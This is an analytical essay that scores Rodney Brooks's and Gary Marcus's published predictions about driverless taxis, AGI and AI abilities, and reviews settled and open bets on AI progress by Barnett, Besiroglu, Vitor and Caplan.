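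The explanation confirms that the cars sometimes wait for a person, but it doesn't include how often this happens on a normal day. In January 2025 Brooks cited unnamed reports of one intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that people believed it was "every few miles". A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had heard from friends that the interval was more than 100 miles.

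If requests for help come at random, a car that needs help every 1.5 miles on average will need it on about 93% of four-mile rides, compared with about 4% for a car that needs help every 100 miles. Most people would accept calling the second car driverless but hesitate to say the same of the first. Brooks now says the rate of human intervention is the key measure of whether self-driving cars will succeed, but the companies don't advertise it.

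#### Miss or not?

The case for a miss is that "driverless" ordinarily means without a driver. A passenger in San Francisco can summon a Waymo, sit alone in the back and get out near the destination. Brooks himself says that the remote staff don't control the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator and only give advice that overrides some of the software's choices. On this view, they are no more driving the car than a dispatcher who radios directions to a taxi driver is driving the taxi.

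Brooks can reply that he ruled out remote help long before his prediction depended on it. In January 2019 he wrote that a driverless service would have no human in the car "or even operating it remotely". Two years later he published questions for reporters to ask about supposedly driverless cars, including whether a remote person could take over "in any way", even just by giving a stuck car a point to drive to. Waymo's staff do something close to that. Brooks also had a reason to care about remote staff, because driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap and each employee adds to their cost.

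But he hasn't applied this standard consistently. In May 2022 he took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors. In *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services*, Brooks (2022) mentions that a friend's Cruise car had got stuck at an intersection three days earlier and that people had come to rescue it. He nevertheless called the service "truly driverless" in January 2023. He changed his mind a year later, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. This suggests that he cares how often the cars need help, but he has never said how rarely they must need it for a service to count as driverless.

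Brooks has a better argument based on the word "arbitrary". Waymo chooses where to pick him up, and it sometimes drops him half a block from his house in the rain when it could stop right outside. That isn't quite "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do". Still, his earlier entries describe marked stops like those for buses, and Waymo's service is much closer to an ordinary taxi than to that.

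He could also argue that he was predicting profitable businesses. In January 2026 he put Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million, but a year earlier he had guessed that the company had spent well over $10 billion in 15 years. If Waymo is still losing money, his 2018 introduction gives him a fair reason not to score the prediction as a miss. That reason is stronger than the use of remote staff, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the cars would work, but he hasn't emphasized it.

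The prediction is probably a miss on an ordinary reading, but that is arguable if Waymo has to be a profitable business, as the introduction requires. Brooks was also wrong about the order of events, however one defines "driverless". He expected taxis with fixed stops to spread to 50 cities before any city had taxis that stop anywhere, but Waymo offered fairly flexible stops when it was in only three cities. In 2018 a commenter named Kevin told Brooks that the order of his predictions was more informative than their dates, and Brooks replied that the order had been part of his analysis.

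#### The same service, graded differently

In July 2026, Brooks agreed to count taxis with remote help toward the 50 cities, explaining that "the world has changed out from under me". The concession made little difference to his record, since Waymo had no realistic chance of reaching 50 cities by the end of 2027. He hasn't made the same concession for his prediction about arbitrary stops, which would then be wrong.

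He also seems to regard that prediction as closed. In July he counted six open dates for cars between 2031 and 2045, which is correct only if the one for 2032 is left out. But Waymo may need less and less human help. If its cars needed none by 2030, the prediction would be wrong even by Brooks's strict definition, and he would have to reopen it to say so.

Brooks has also chosen different standards for the taxis and the LLMs, and each one suits him. He says that Waymo's service only looks like what he predicted and works differently underneath. With LLMs, he accepts something that looked new to the public even though it is built on deep learning. He can fairly answer that one prediction was about a service and the other about what people generally agree on, but he would do worse if he applied either standard to both. If he went by appearances, he would lose the taxi prediction, and if he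 went by the underlying technology, he would still be waiting for the next big thing.

Brooks's other example of hemming and hawing is flying cars, where a careful definition helps a lot. Companies now use the term for electric multi-rotor helicopters, which can't drive on roads. Brooks describes a journalist who needed seven days of training, and a flight suit to protect his clothes from vomit, before he could fly a one-seat model. That model plainly fails Brooks's 2018 definition, which specified office clothes and only a few hours of training. He defined "driverless" less carefully, which leaves much more to argue about.

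### The executives' forecasts

Brooks's strongest evidence that he was right about cars is the failure of other people's forecasts. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 forecasts by executives on his 2017 slide had reached their deadlines, and Brooks reported that none had come true, either on time or later. He had counted 21 forecasts in January 2021 and doesn't explain the difference. One of the last to fail was Jaguar and Land Rover's promise of fully autonomous cars by 2024.

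In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that together they would eat every such taxi in service at the end of 2020, but there were none by then.

This is good evidence that the industry was far too optimistic, although the executives' forecasts overlap, as do Brooks's own taxi predictions. If any of the executives promised a taxi service like Waymo's, the claim that none of their forecasts has come true, even late, may also depend on Brooks's strict definition.

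Brooks fares less well in this comparison on his prediction about arbitrary stops. If Waymo's service counts, an executive who had promised such a service in one city by 2020 would have been about four years too early, while Brooks was at least eight years too late. Brooks did much better on how quickly the taxis would spread. He predicted that they would reach ten cities no earlier than 2025, and in July 2026 he expected Waymo to do so by the end of the year.

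### What outsiders make of the grades

Journalists have sometimes been too kind to the scorecard. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recommended it to readers and said that the authorities had vindicated skeptics by ordering robotaxis off the streets. Cruise had suspended its service under pressure from regulators, and General Motors closed it down in December 2024. But Waymo provided four million rides that same year.

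The column quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon. He gave no date and said only that it "may" happen, so he can't be graded on it. Nearly three years later it hasn't come, and it would now be one of his clearest errors if he had dated it "BY 2025".

A commenter on Hacker News was more critical. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the thread about that year's review, the user sashank_1509 called Brooks "too self-congratulatory" about Waymo. The user thought Brooks's standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it, and suspected that he would find a reason to dismiss even a rate of one intervention per 1,000 miles. That may be unfair, since Brooks later counted Waymo's service toward his prediction about 50 cities. But he could easily answer the criticism by naming a rate that would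 satisfy him.

Another user, qznc, said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on an independent site such as Metaculus or Manifold. Doing so would have helped with the driverless taxi predictions, because traders would probably have asked in 2018 whether remote help counted. It would have helped less with the prediction about the "next big thing", because an independent judge would have found that term just as hard to define.

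Brooks said in January 2026 that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. This is fair for robots, where he expected demonstrations that never came, but harder to accept for the whole list. By January 2023 he had graded 14 predictions as accurate and only one as too pessimistic, apparently an AI prediction that he admits was "hot headed". The taxi service with arbitrary stops would be a second, and he would have been too pessimistic about it by eight years.

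## Gary Marcus's own prediction lists and his unaccepted challenges

Like Brooks, Marcus grades his own predictions, but he often makes them for a single year. He says 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. His count is roughly fair, but most of the 17 were safe, and only about three contradicted anything prominent people were predicting at the time. He has also twice challenged Elon Musk to bet against him, and Musk doesn't seem to have accepted either challenge.

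### Five tasks for 2029

At the end of May 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus replied with five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, starting with the one that most people find easiest:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
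3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
5. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can verify.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks, no matter who built it. Marcus reasoned that if AI managed only one or two, nobody could call it general. He had adapted the tasks from a list he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. All except cooking were later included in his bet with Brundage.

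Some people who were more hopeful about AGI liked Marcus's terms. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined "AGI" in its current sense, said he was happy with Marcus's definition, which required flexibility along with resourcefulness and reliability of at least human level. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thought passing the tests would be real progress, according to Wadhwa and Marcus.

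Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's $100,000, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet, but no one had taken the other side.

### A vaguer offer for more money

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He argued that AI hardware was growing about tenfold every six to nine months and that software breakthroughs would add to this. Marcus disputed the prediction on X, and moments later an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus proposed the new sum to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

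Marcus would almost certainly have won. In its review of the year, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do one of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet, and ordinary adults can do several of the others. But the letter specified no tasks or threshold. If Musk had accepted, he could have pointed to some difficult exam on which a model beat every human, and the two men would have had to argue about what "smarter" meant. The 2022 offer was for a twentieth of the money but had much better terms.

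Musk had also predicted that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years. Marcus left this prediction out of the challenge because he didn't understand it.

### What an unaccepted offer shows

An offer to bet is good evidence of what the challenger believes only if there is a real chance he will have to honor it. If Marcus thought Musk had a 1% chance of accepting the 2022 bet, his $100,000 offer carried an expected loss of only $1,000, even if he was certain to lose. Anyone can offer a large sum that nobody is likely to collect. One reader jokingly responded to the 2024 letter by offering $50 million, provided the money came from venture capitalists and not from him.

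The challenger also gets attention. Marcus's 2022 post had nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours, and The Next Web (2022) reported that experts were asking "the world's richest blusterer" to put up his money.

Musk's silence is especially weak evidence that he lacked confidence, because forecasters thought he had the better side. In June 2022 Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) that forecasters on Metaculus expected Musk to win if he accepted. He suggested that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by stepping in. By December 2024 the forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of managing more than two of the tasks before 2030. For someone who believed that figure, a bet of $500,000 at even odds would have been worth

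0.96 × $500,000 − 0.04 × $500,000 = $460,000

on average. If Musk had thought about the offer at all, he might simply have decided that this wasn't worth his time.

These forecasts also count in Marcus's favor, because he published terms on which informed people expected him to lose, and two years later he was still clarifying them instead of withdrawing them. The letter also set no closing date, so Musk could in principle have waited until AI had done two of the tasks and then accepted. If Marcus meant to leave the offer open, it was riskier than it looks.

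Nathan Young has also bet against Marcus, as Brundage did. Young's 2025 bet was on whether Waymo or Tesla would do better with robotaxis, and Metaculus (2025) opened a question on who would win.

### How forecasters rate the five tasks

Forecasters have generally expected AI to do everything on the 2022 list except cook. The figures below come from different dates, and the Metaculus figures for films, novels and proofs are nearly two years old.

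| Task | Metaculus, before 2030 | Manifold, by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 99% (December 2024) | |
| Novels | 99% (December 2024) | 96% (April 2025) |
| Cooking | 27% (October 2024) | |
| Code | 95% (September 2025) | 80% (July 2025) |
| Proofs | 90% (December 2024) | 83% (May 2026) |
| More than two of the five | 96% (December 2024) | |

The forecast for novels is the best supported. Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* drew forecasts from 402 people, and forecasters on Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* were similarly confident. The 296 forecasters who answered Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* were pessimistic about cooking. Metaculus listed its figure for code beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023), a related question about longer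 programs.

The Manifold figures for code and proofs are for easier tasks than the ones Marcus set, so the traders and Marcus could both be right. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, the market's author will accept a system that can convert at least 75% of the proofs posted that year to the main online archive of mathematics papers. A system with a 75% success rate would have a 0.3% chance of converting all 20 papers in the Brundage bet, if its successes were independent. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, the author calls "bug-free" silly and untestable, and will accept code with no more bugs than a human's. The author also ignores the ban on gluing libraries together, because it isn't clear what Marcus wants.

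Neither site had declared any of the tasks done by the dates in the table, and nobody seems to have formally judged one met since. Of the four tasks shared with the Brundage bet, AI has arguably now done the novel and proof tasks, but nobody has shown that it can do the film or code tasks. If AI still can't do the cooking task, it would need to complete any three of those four by the end of 2029. Marcus's later condition that one system must do all three probably matters less than it would have in 2022, because the leading models now handle text, code and mathematics together.

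In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters still gave Marcus a 96% chance of losing the bet that Musk had ignored, but they favored him to win the one that Brundage accepted. The Brundage bet ends two years earlier and requires AI to do prize-caliber work.

### Regrading the 2025 list

The day after he announced the Brundage bet, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with 17 high-confidence predictions, six medium-confidence and two low-confidence. By 22 December 2025, when the blog post *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025) discussed his review, he had graded the high-confidence group and counted 16 of the 17 as correct. He didn't grade them one by one or say which one was wrong.

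One of the 17 repeats three predictions he made about OpenAI's o3 an hour before the company announced it. The table gives new grades for the other 16. "Contested" means prominent people, or a sizable minority of forecasters, expected otherwise.

| Prediction for 2025, shortened | Precise? | Contested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | No | Yes | Right |
| No single system does more than four tasks in the Brundage bet | Fairly | Yes | Right |
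| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Fairly | No | Right |
| AI replaces few if any radiologists | Fairly | No | Right |
| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | Fairly | No | Right |
| Government AI safety institutes have little legal authority | Fairly | No | Right |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Yes | No | Right |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors continue (three predictions) | No | No | Right |
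| AI models earn modest profits or none | No | No | Right |
| Power use rises, and few companies are open about theirs | No | No | Right |
| Agents are hyped but unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Partly | No | Arguable |
| OpenAI previews products long before they are solid and widely available | No | No | Arguable |
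| The US regulates little, and much of the world looks to Europe | No | No | Arguable |

On this reading, 12 of the 16 predictions were right and four are arguable, so Marcus's own count is reasonable. But only two of the 12 clear successes were contested. Nine of the 17 predictions were that something would "continue", and a person who expected 2025 to be much like 2024 would have got nearly all of those right without any knowledge of neural networks. On profits, for example, Marcus himself noted that OpenAI didn't expect any before 2029.

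Even the predictions with numbers were often safe. Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within a year. In the United States alone, 10% is about 17 million people, so AI would have had to cause an economic upheaval to prove him wrong. One reader asked whether 0% would count as "less than 10%". Another pointed out that nobody knows how to measure replacement, because companies have their own reasons to credit AI with job cuts or deny that it caused them.

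The prediction about the ten tasks is the best on the list because it has a number and a deadline, and as late as September 2025 Manifold traders still thought there was a real chance that Marcus would be wrong. He also had a wide margin for error. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do the code task, but even counting the novels task, that makes only two of the ten.

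His prediction about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is harder to grade. It was fairly bold, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote days later that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. By the end of the year many programmers were using agents for much of their work. Marcus can reply that programming is one of the narrow uses he allowed for, or that the agents were useful but not reliable. There is some evidence that they were unreliable, since even Opus 4.6 was inconsistent on long programming tasks in early 2026.

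#### Finding the miss

In his review, Marcus mentions six of the 17 predictions as successes: those about AGI, the ten tasks, profits, reliability, hallucinations and agents. The miss must be one of the other 11, and it is most likely the one about regulation. As predicted, the United States passed few rules to protect consumers from AI, but it is doubtful that the world increasingly looked to Europe for guidance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay important parts of its AI law.

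Two other predictions are debatable. OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public when it announced the model in August 2025, which doesn't fit the prediction about early previews, although o3 had come out about four months after its announcement. Driverless cars stayed in a modest number of cities, and Brooks was still confident in July 2026 that they wouldn't reach 50 big US cities before 2028. But "mainly in the West" is doubtful if it means Western countries, because Baidu was running a large driverless service in China. Marcus has a better case if he meant the western United States.

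Brooks grades each of his predicted dates, so readers can dispute the taxi prediction without first working out how he scored it.

#### The predictions he left out of the score

Marcus scored only his high-confidence predictions. Including the medium-confidence ones would have lowered his score. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from just over $150 billion to $500 billion. He also expected some European models to catch up with those from the United States and China, but they didn't.

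One of Marcus's low-confidence predictions, that generative AI might play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack, turned out surprisingly well. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, so it is debatable whether the attack was large-scale. Still, this prediction was riskier than his prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue, and it would have earned him more credit if he had made it with more confidence.

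Reporting confident predictions separately is reasonable, since a forecaster should be right about them more often. If "high confidence" meant 95%, Marcus should have expected about 16 successes out of 17, which is what he reported. But he gave no probabilities, so nobody can say whether he was well calibrated. He also hedged the valuation prediction with "could well be", so it could never clearly fail.

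### Predictions for 2026

The 2026 list is shorter and, if anything, vaguer. Its first prediction is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree. That doubt has held up less well than the prediction, because AI's progress during 2026 revived the debate about AGI. Marcus maintains that AGI hasn't arrived, and he is probably right by his 2022 definition, which requires human-level reliability. But the list contains no tasks that could settle whether it has.

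He also predicted that humanoid home robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product", which looks right so far. The prediction was fairly safe, since two well-known technology reviewers had already panned an early prototype when he wrote, but it contradicted the robot makers' promises.

His prediction that work on new approaches to AI would "escalate" could hardly fail, since a few more papers or start-ups would be enough.

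Marcus wrote that 2025 would come to be known as the peak of the AI bubble, and that Wall Street had begun to lose confidence in generative AI. Valuations kept rising in 2026, which would normally count against him, but he had added that they "may go up before they fall". Because he also set no deadline, he can trace any later crash back to 2025. The prediction would have been testable if he had named a company and a maximum valuation for it at the end of 2026.

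Marcus expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, and it did, although this was already likely when he wrote. In August 2025, a political fund backed by AI investors had announced more than $100 million for those elections. He also wrote that Donald Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, a prediction that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

The seventh prediction is that the list will be less accurate than the one for 2025. Scoring it produces a paradox if the other six all come true. If the seventh counts as right, Marcus scores seven out of seven, which is better than the 2025 score of 16 out of 17, so the prediction is wrong. If it counts as wrong, he scores six out of seven, which is worse than the 2025 score, so the prediction is right. The simplest solution is to leave it out of the score. The prediction also excuses a poor score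 in advance, though Marcus gave a sensible reason for it: he thought researchers had become more willing to try ideas other than LLMs, which made real progress more likely.

### Predictions for 2029

By August 2025 Marcus had also made nine predictions about 2029, which are separate from the challenge to Musk and cover the industry more broadly. Manifold shows traders' estimates of how likely each is to come true.

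| Prediction for 2029, shortened | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China and the US are basically tied in LLMs | 17% | 22% |
| Pure LLMs still hallucinate | 73% | 67% |
| Pure LLMs still make stupid errors | 48% | 50% |
| Profit margins for LLMs are slim | 37% | 50% |
| Human experts still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 78% | 76% |
| Some occupations that existed in 2025 have disappeared | 82% | 90% |
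| Driverless taxi rides are common, but in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people | 54% | 59% |
| Specialized models still beat general chatbots in many domains | 86% | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over five feet tall are still demos | 31% | 32% |

The March estimates add up to about 5.3 successes out of nine, so traders expected a much lower score than his 16 out of 17. Few people had traded in the market by then, so its figures deserve little weight. But the comparison suggests that this list is riskier, which is to Marcus's credit. Most of these traders doubted, for example, his prediction that humanoid robots over five feet tall will still be demos in 2029.

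The two predictions about errors are weaker because they concern only "pure" LLMs, and Marcus allows that other designs may do better. A chatbot in 2029 will probably also use search, a calculator and programs that check its answers, so he could say that it isn't a pure LLM. He could then be right even if every chatbot people use had stopped making things up. An opponent would want him to say which of today's products count as pure.

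The driverless taxi prediction is more likely to come true than the estimates indicate. The world has several thousand cities of over 100,000 people, but Waymo hoped to reach only ten major ones by the end of 2026. Traders may have been more worried about whether the rides would be "common".

The user who set up the market had already seen "questionable takes" from people who scored their own predictions, but the alternatives weren't obviously better. The user was reluctant to let an LLM settle a market partly about LLM errors, and a poll of traders would be biased because they have a stake in the answer.

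### Hyped deadlines and safe predictions

Marcus's record looks best on deadlines that other people had promoted. In the 2022 letter he "absolutely" guaranteed that Musk wouldn't ship cars that could drive themselves anywhere, without human help, that year or the next. Musk had been promising something like this since 2015, and he didn't deliver it in either year. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring no great leap beyond GPT-4 and no robust solution to hallucinations. Fans expected GPT-5 throughout that year, but it didn't appear until August 2025. Marcus was also right that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025.

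At the end of 2024, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he hadn't been sure that OpenAI could raise another big round. He also conceded that he had overstated that year's disillusionment with AI, and that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he feared. These admissions were more specific than the score of 16 out of 17 that he gave himself a year later without explanation.

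The case against Marcus is that many of his predictions would be true in almost any plausible future. One reader made this point by rewriting his 2025 list from an AI enthusiast's perspective. "No AGI this year" became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!", and the prediction about jobs became a forecast that AI might replace up to 5% of the workforce, or even 10%. The rewritten predictions were mostly consistent with the originals, and an enthusiast could have claimed a good score for the same year.

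The list also contains little about how quickly AI would improve. If a model makes up 10% of its citations one year and 1% the next, hallucinations "haunt" generative AI in both years, but a lawyer or a doctor would care a lot about the difference. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, yet none of the 16 predictions in the table directly concerns progress in mathematics. Marcus could make his next list much more informative by naming a public test of hallucination and the lowest error rate he expects any system to reach on it by the end of the year.

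## Bets on AI ability that have been settled

Skeptics have lost two of the three best-documented bets on what AI can do, and they will very probably lose the third. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet in 2022 that AI would reach few of seven milestones, and both paid up in 2023, years before the deadlines. A blog commenter called Vitor bet that image generators still wouldn't be able to draw some odd scenes by mid-2025, but by then they could. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI wouldn't earn A grades on his exams. That bet still seems to be open, although AI has already earned one A.

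The table lists separately whether a skeptic lost the bet under its terms, whether he conceded, and whether he changed his mind about AI in general, because each can happen without the next.

| Bet | Was the condition met? | Did the loser concede? | Did his wider view change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Very probably, by July 2025 | Yes, in March and December 2023 | Barnett's did, before he conceded |
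| Caplan, 2023 | Nobody seems to have run the full test | Apparently not | He still bets against extreme economic change |
| Vitor, 2022 | Yes, on 1 June 2025 | Yes, in July 2025 | Unknown |

These losses make skeptics look worse than they are, because someone who bets that AI won't do something by a certain date can lose before that date but can't win until it arrives.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the discussion site LessWrong argued that AI had a more than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous levels of ability within three to seven years. On 9 April, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They would win if no more than one of seven events happened by the deadline. Opponents could choose even odds and a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in the skeptics' favor and a deadline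 of 1 January 2030.

The last column gives an informal reading of what had happened by the earlier deadline.

| Event | Main condition | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject | Unclear |
| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | More than 90% without a calculator | Very probably happened |
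| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the hardest problems solved at the first attempt | Unclear |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal on problems the AI hadn't trained on | Happened |
| A robot that does the dishes | Under 1% errors, at close to human speed | Not shown |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

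The skeptics would lose if two of the events occurred, and the two in mathematics did. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had solved about 95% of a sample of the MATH problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the competition's coordinators graded its answers.

Several of the other events are hard to check. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but a model with a high average could still do poorly in one subject. Researchers later found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so even a model that knew the subject perfectly might not reach 80% in it. The Tesla event required the company to publish a count of the mistakes human drivers had prevented, so it couldn't happen without that document, however well the cars drove.

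Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

#### What the odds meant

Barnett and Besiroglu's break-even probability was 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% (500/2,000) for the 2030 bet. When they made the bets, Barnett wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 one. He took it anyway because he thought his chance of winning was above 25%.

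Some readers objected that the offer didn't challenge the post it responded to. The post put the chance of dangerous AI at a little over 30%, while anyone who took the 2030 bet needed to be at least 75% sure of two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than AGI. That seems right, but it also means the skeptics were betting against fairly modest progress.

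Another reader complained that Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet offered a return of only 33% over almost eight years. That is less than 4% a year, which an index fund might well beat, so someone who believed in rapid progress could still sensibly refuse the bet.

The rule about "no more than one" event was also harsher than it looks. Suppose each of the seven had only a 25% chance of happening by 2026, and they were independent. The skeptics' chance of winning would have been

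0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 44%,

so they would have been more likely to lose than to win, even though they were right to doubt each event taken alone. If all seven had happened together or not at all, their chance would have been 75%. The truth was probably somewhere in between, since a better language model helps with several of the tests but doesn't do much for a robot's grip.

#### Barnett changes his mind

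Barnett began to doubt his side within about three months. Google's model Minerva had solved more than half of the MATH problems, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula, and that the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He lowered his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were exactly the break-even probabilities, so he no longer had any reason to want either bet.

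Barnett insisted that he had learned mainly that the test was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. He had looked at the problems and could say what was wrong with them, and he promised to pay if he lost. A critic could still call this goalpost shifting, because he lowered his opinion of the test just as AI was about to pass it. One of his opponents offered to replace MATH with a test closer to what he had meant. Barnett declined, saying that he didn't know of a better one and had already been careless once.

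On 4 November 2022 he announced that he would probably lose. His review of the seven events was unusually harsh:

- A model could score 25% on MMLU by guessing, so 80% in a subject didn't show great competence.
- Companies had been doubling the computing used in their largest training runs about every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 2⁷, or 128.
- A program could pass the tests in APPS without being correct.
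- An Olympiad gold medal was probably easier than he had assumed.
- Most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the Tesla standard wasn't very high.

He stood by only the dishwashing robot. He was probably too hard on himself about Tesla, which doesn't seem to have published anything that meets the condition.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality, and that such a win didn't interest him. He didn't ask Besiroglu to join him, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners accepted the early payment but kept the option of reversing it if the bet turned out differently, and later confirmed that Barnett and Besiroglu had both paid.

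Neither man had clearly lost under the written terms when he conceded. In early 2025 traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. Barnett had commented there that they could win if researchers stopped publishing results on the tests he had chosen. By 2025 AI companies rarely reported scores on APPS, one of those tests, presumably because they had moved on to harder ones.

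Barnett had changed his wider view before he paid. In December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his median date for AI that transforms the economy from around 2070 to 2047. He counted the economy as transformed once world output grew by more than 30% in a year. Because of ChatGPT, he now thought a language model could keep a long chain of reasoning on track, though he put his change of mind down to not having known what such models could already do. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20.

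One reader thought Barnett should have moved his forecast much further. The reader argued that the bet tested the original post's forecast, so losing it meant that dangerous AI was likely between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that his date depended on what people meant by AGI. It had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for software that does well in college exams, but was still 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life.

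Barnett's answer is better, because the milestones could easily happen without short timelines. The bet could therefore give strong evidence against short timelines but only weak evidence for them. Suppose a reader had given short timelines a 30% chance, and thought the chance of seeing two of the events was 95% if timelines were short and 50% otherwise (the last two numbers are invented). Seeing two events should raise the 30% to about 45%, while a win for the skeptics should have lowered it to about 4%.

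### Caplan's exams

Even before he conceded, Barnett had bet on the other side, prepaying $500 in January 2023 to Caplan, a professor at George Mason University who thought AI was greatly overrated. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's latest labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

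Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029 and grade its answers as if a student had written them. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A- on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins the $500.

Caplan grades the exams that decide whether he loses money. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok or to someone else they both accept. The arbiter can't raise a grade but can throw out an exam and substitute an older one. If the arbiter excludes more than four exams, Caplan returns the $500 and the bet is off. This safeguard is reasonable and much better than having no appeal.

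Although the stakes are equal, the financial terms favor Caplan. If he loses, he will presumably return Barnett's $500 and add $500 of his own, although the terms say only that he "owes" $500. If Barnett could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, his $500 would have grown to about $633 by early 2029, so he would need a 63% chance of receiving $1,000 to break even. Caplan says the terms compensate Barnett for inflation, but he doesn't explain how. Caplan's heirs also keep the $500 if death or incapacity prevents either man from carrying out the bet.

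#### From a D to an A

Caplan later tested GPT-4, and the most informative result comes from an exam he wrote for fall 2023. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. GPT-4 came out before he wrote the questions, so the original model can't have learned the answers in training. Caplan prefaced the results with a quotation from the Bible's story of Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he could touch the wounds.

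The bet requires As on at least five of six exams, so one A doesn't settle it. If the exams are independent, an AI with an 80% chance of an A on each has a 66% chance of earning at least five. At 90% per exam, this rises to 89%. Still, GPT-4 scored 24 points above the cutoff, and the AI that Barnett eventually chooses will be much stronger. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

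Caplan doesn't seem to have published a formal concession, and he has no obligation to. His habits suggest that he may wait. In a post about his political bets, Caplan (2016) was proud of his "perfect public betting record". He would lose his Brexit bet only if Britain actually left the European Union, and he said he would pay when it did "and not a minute before". Barnett paid when he stopped expecting to win, while Caplan pays once the agreed event has happened. Caplan's rule gives outsiders a cleaner record, but they can't tell from a late payment when he changed his mind.

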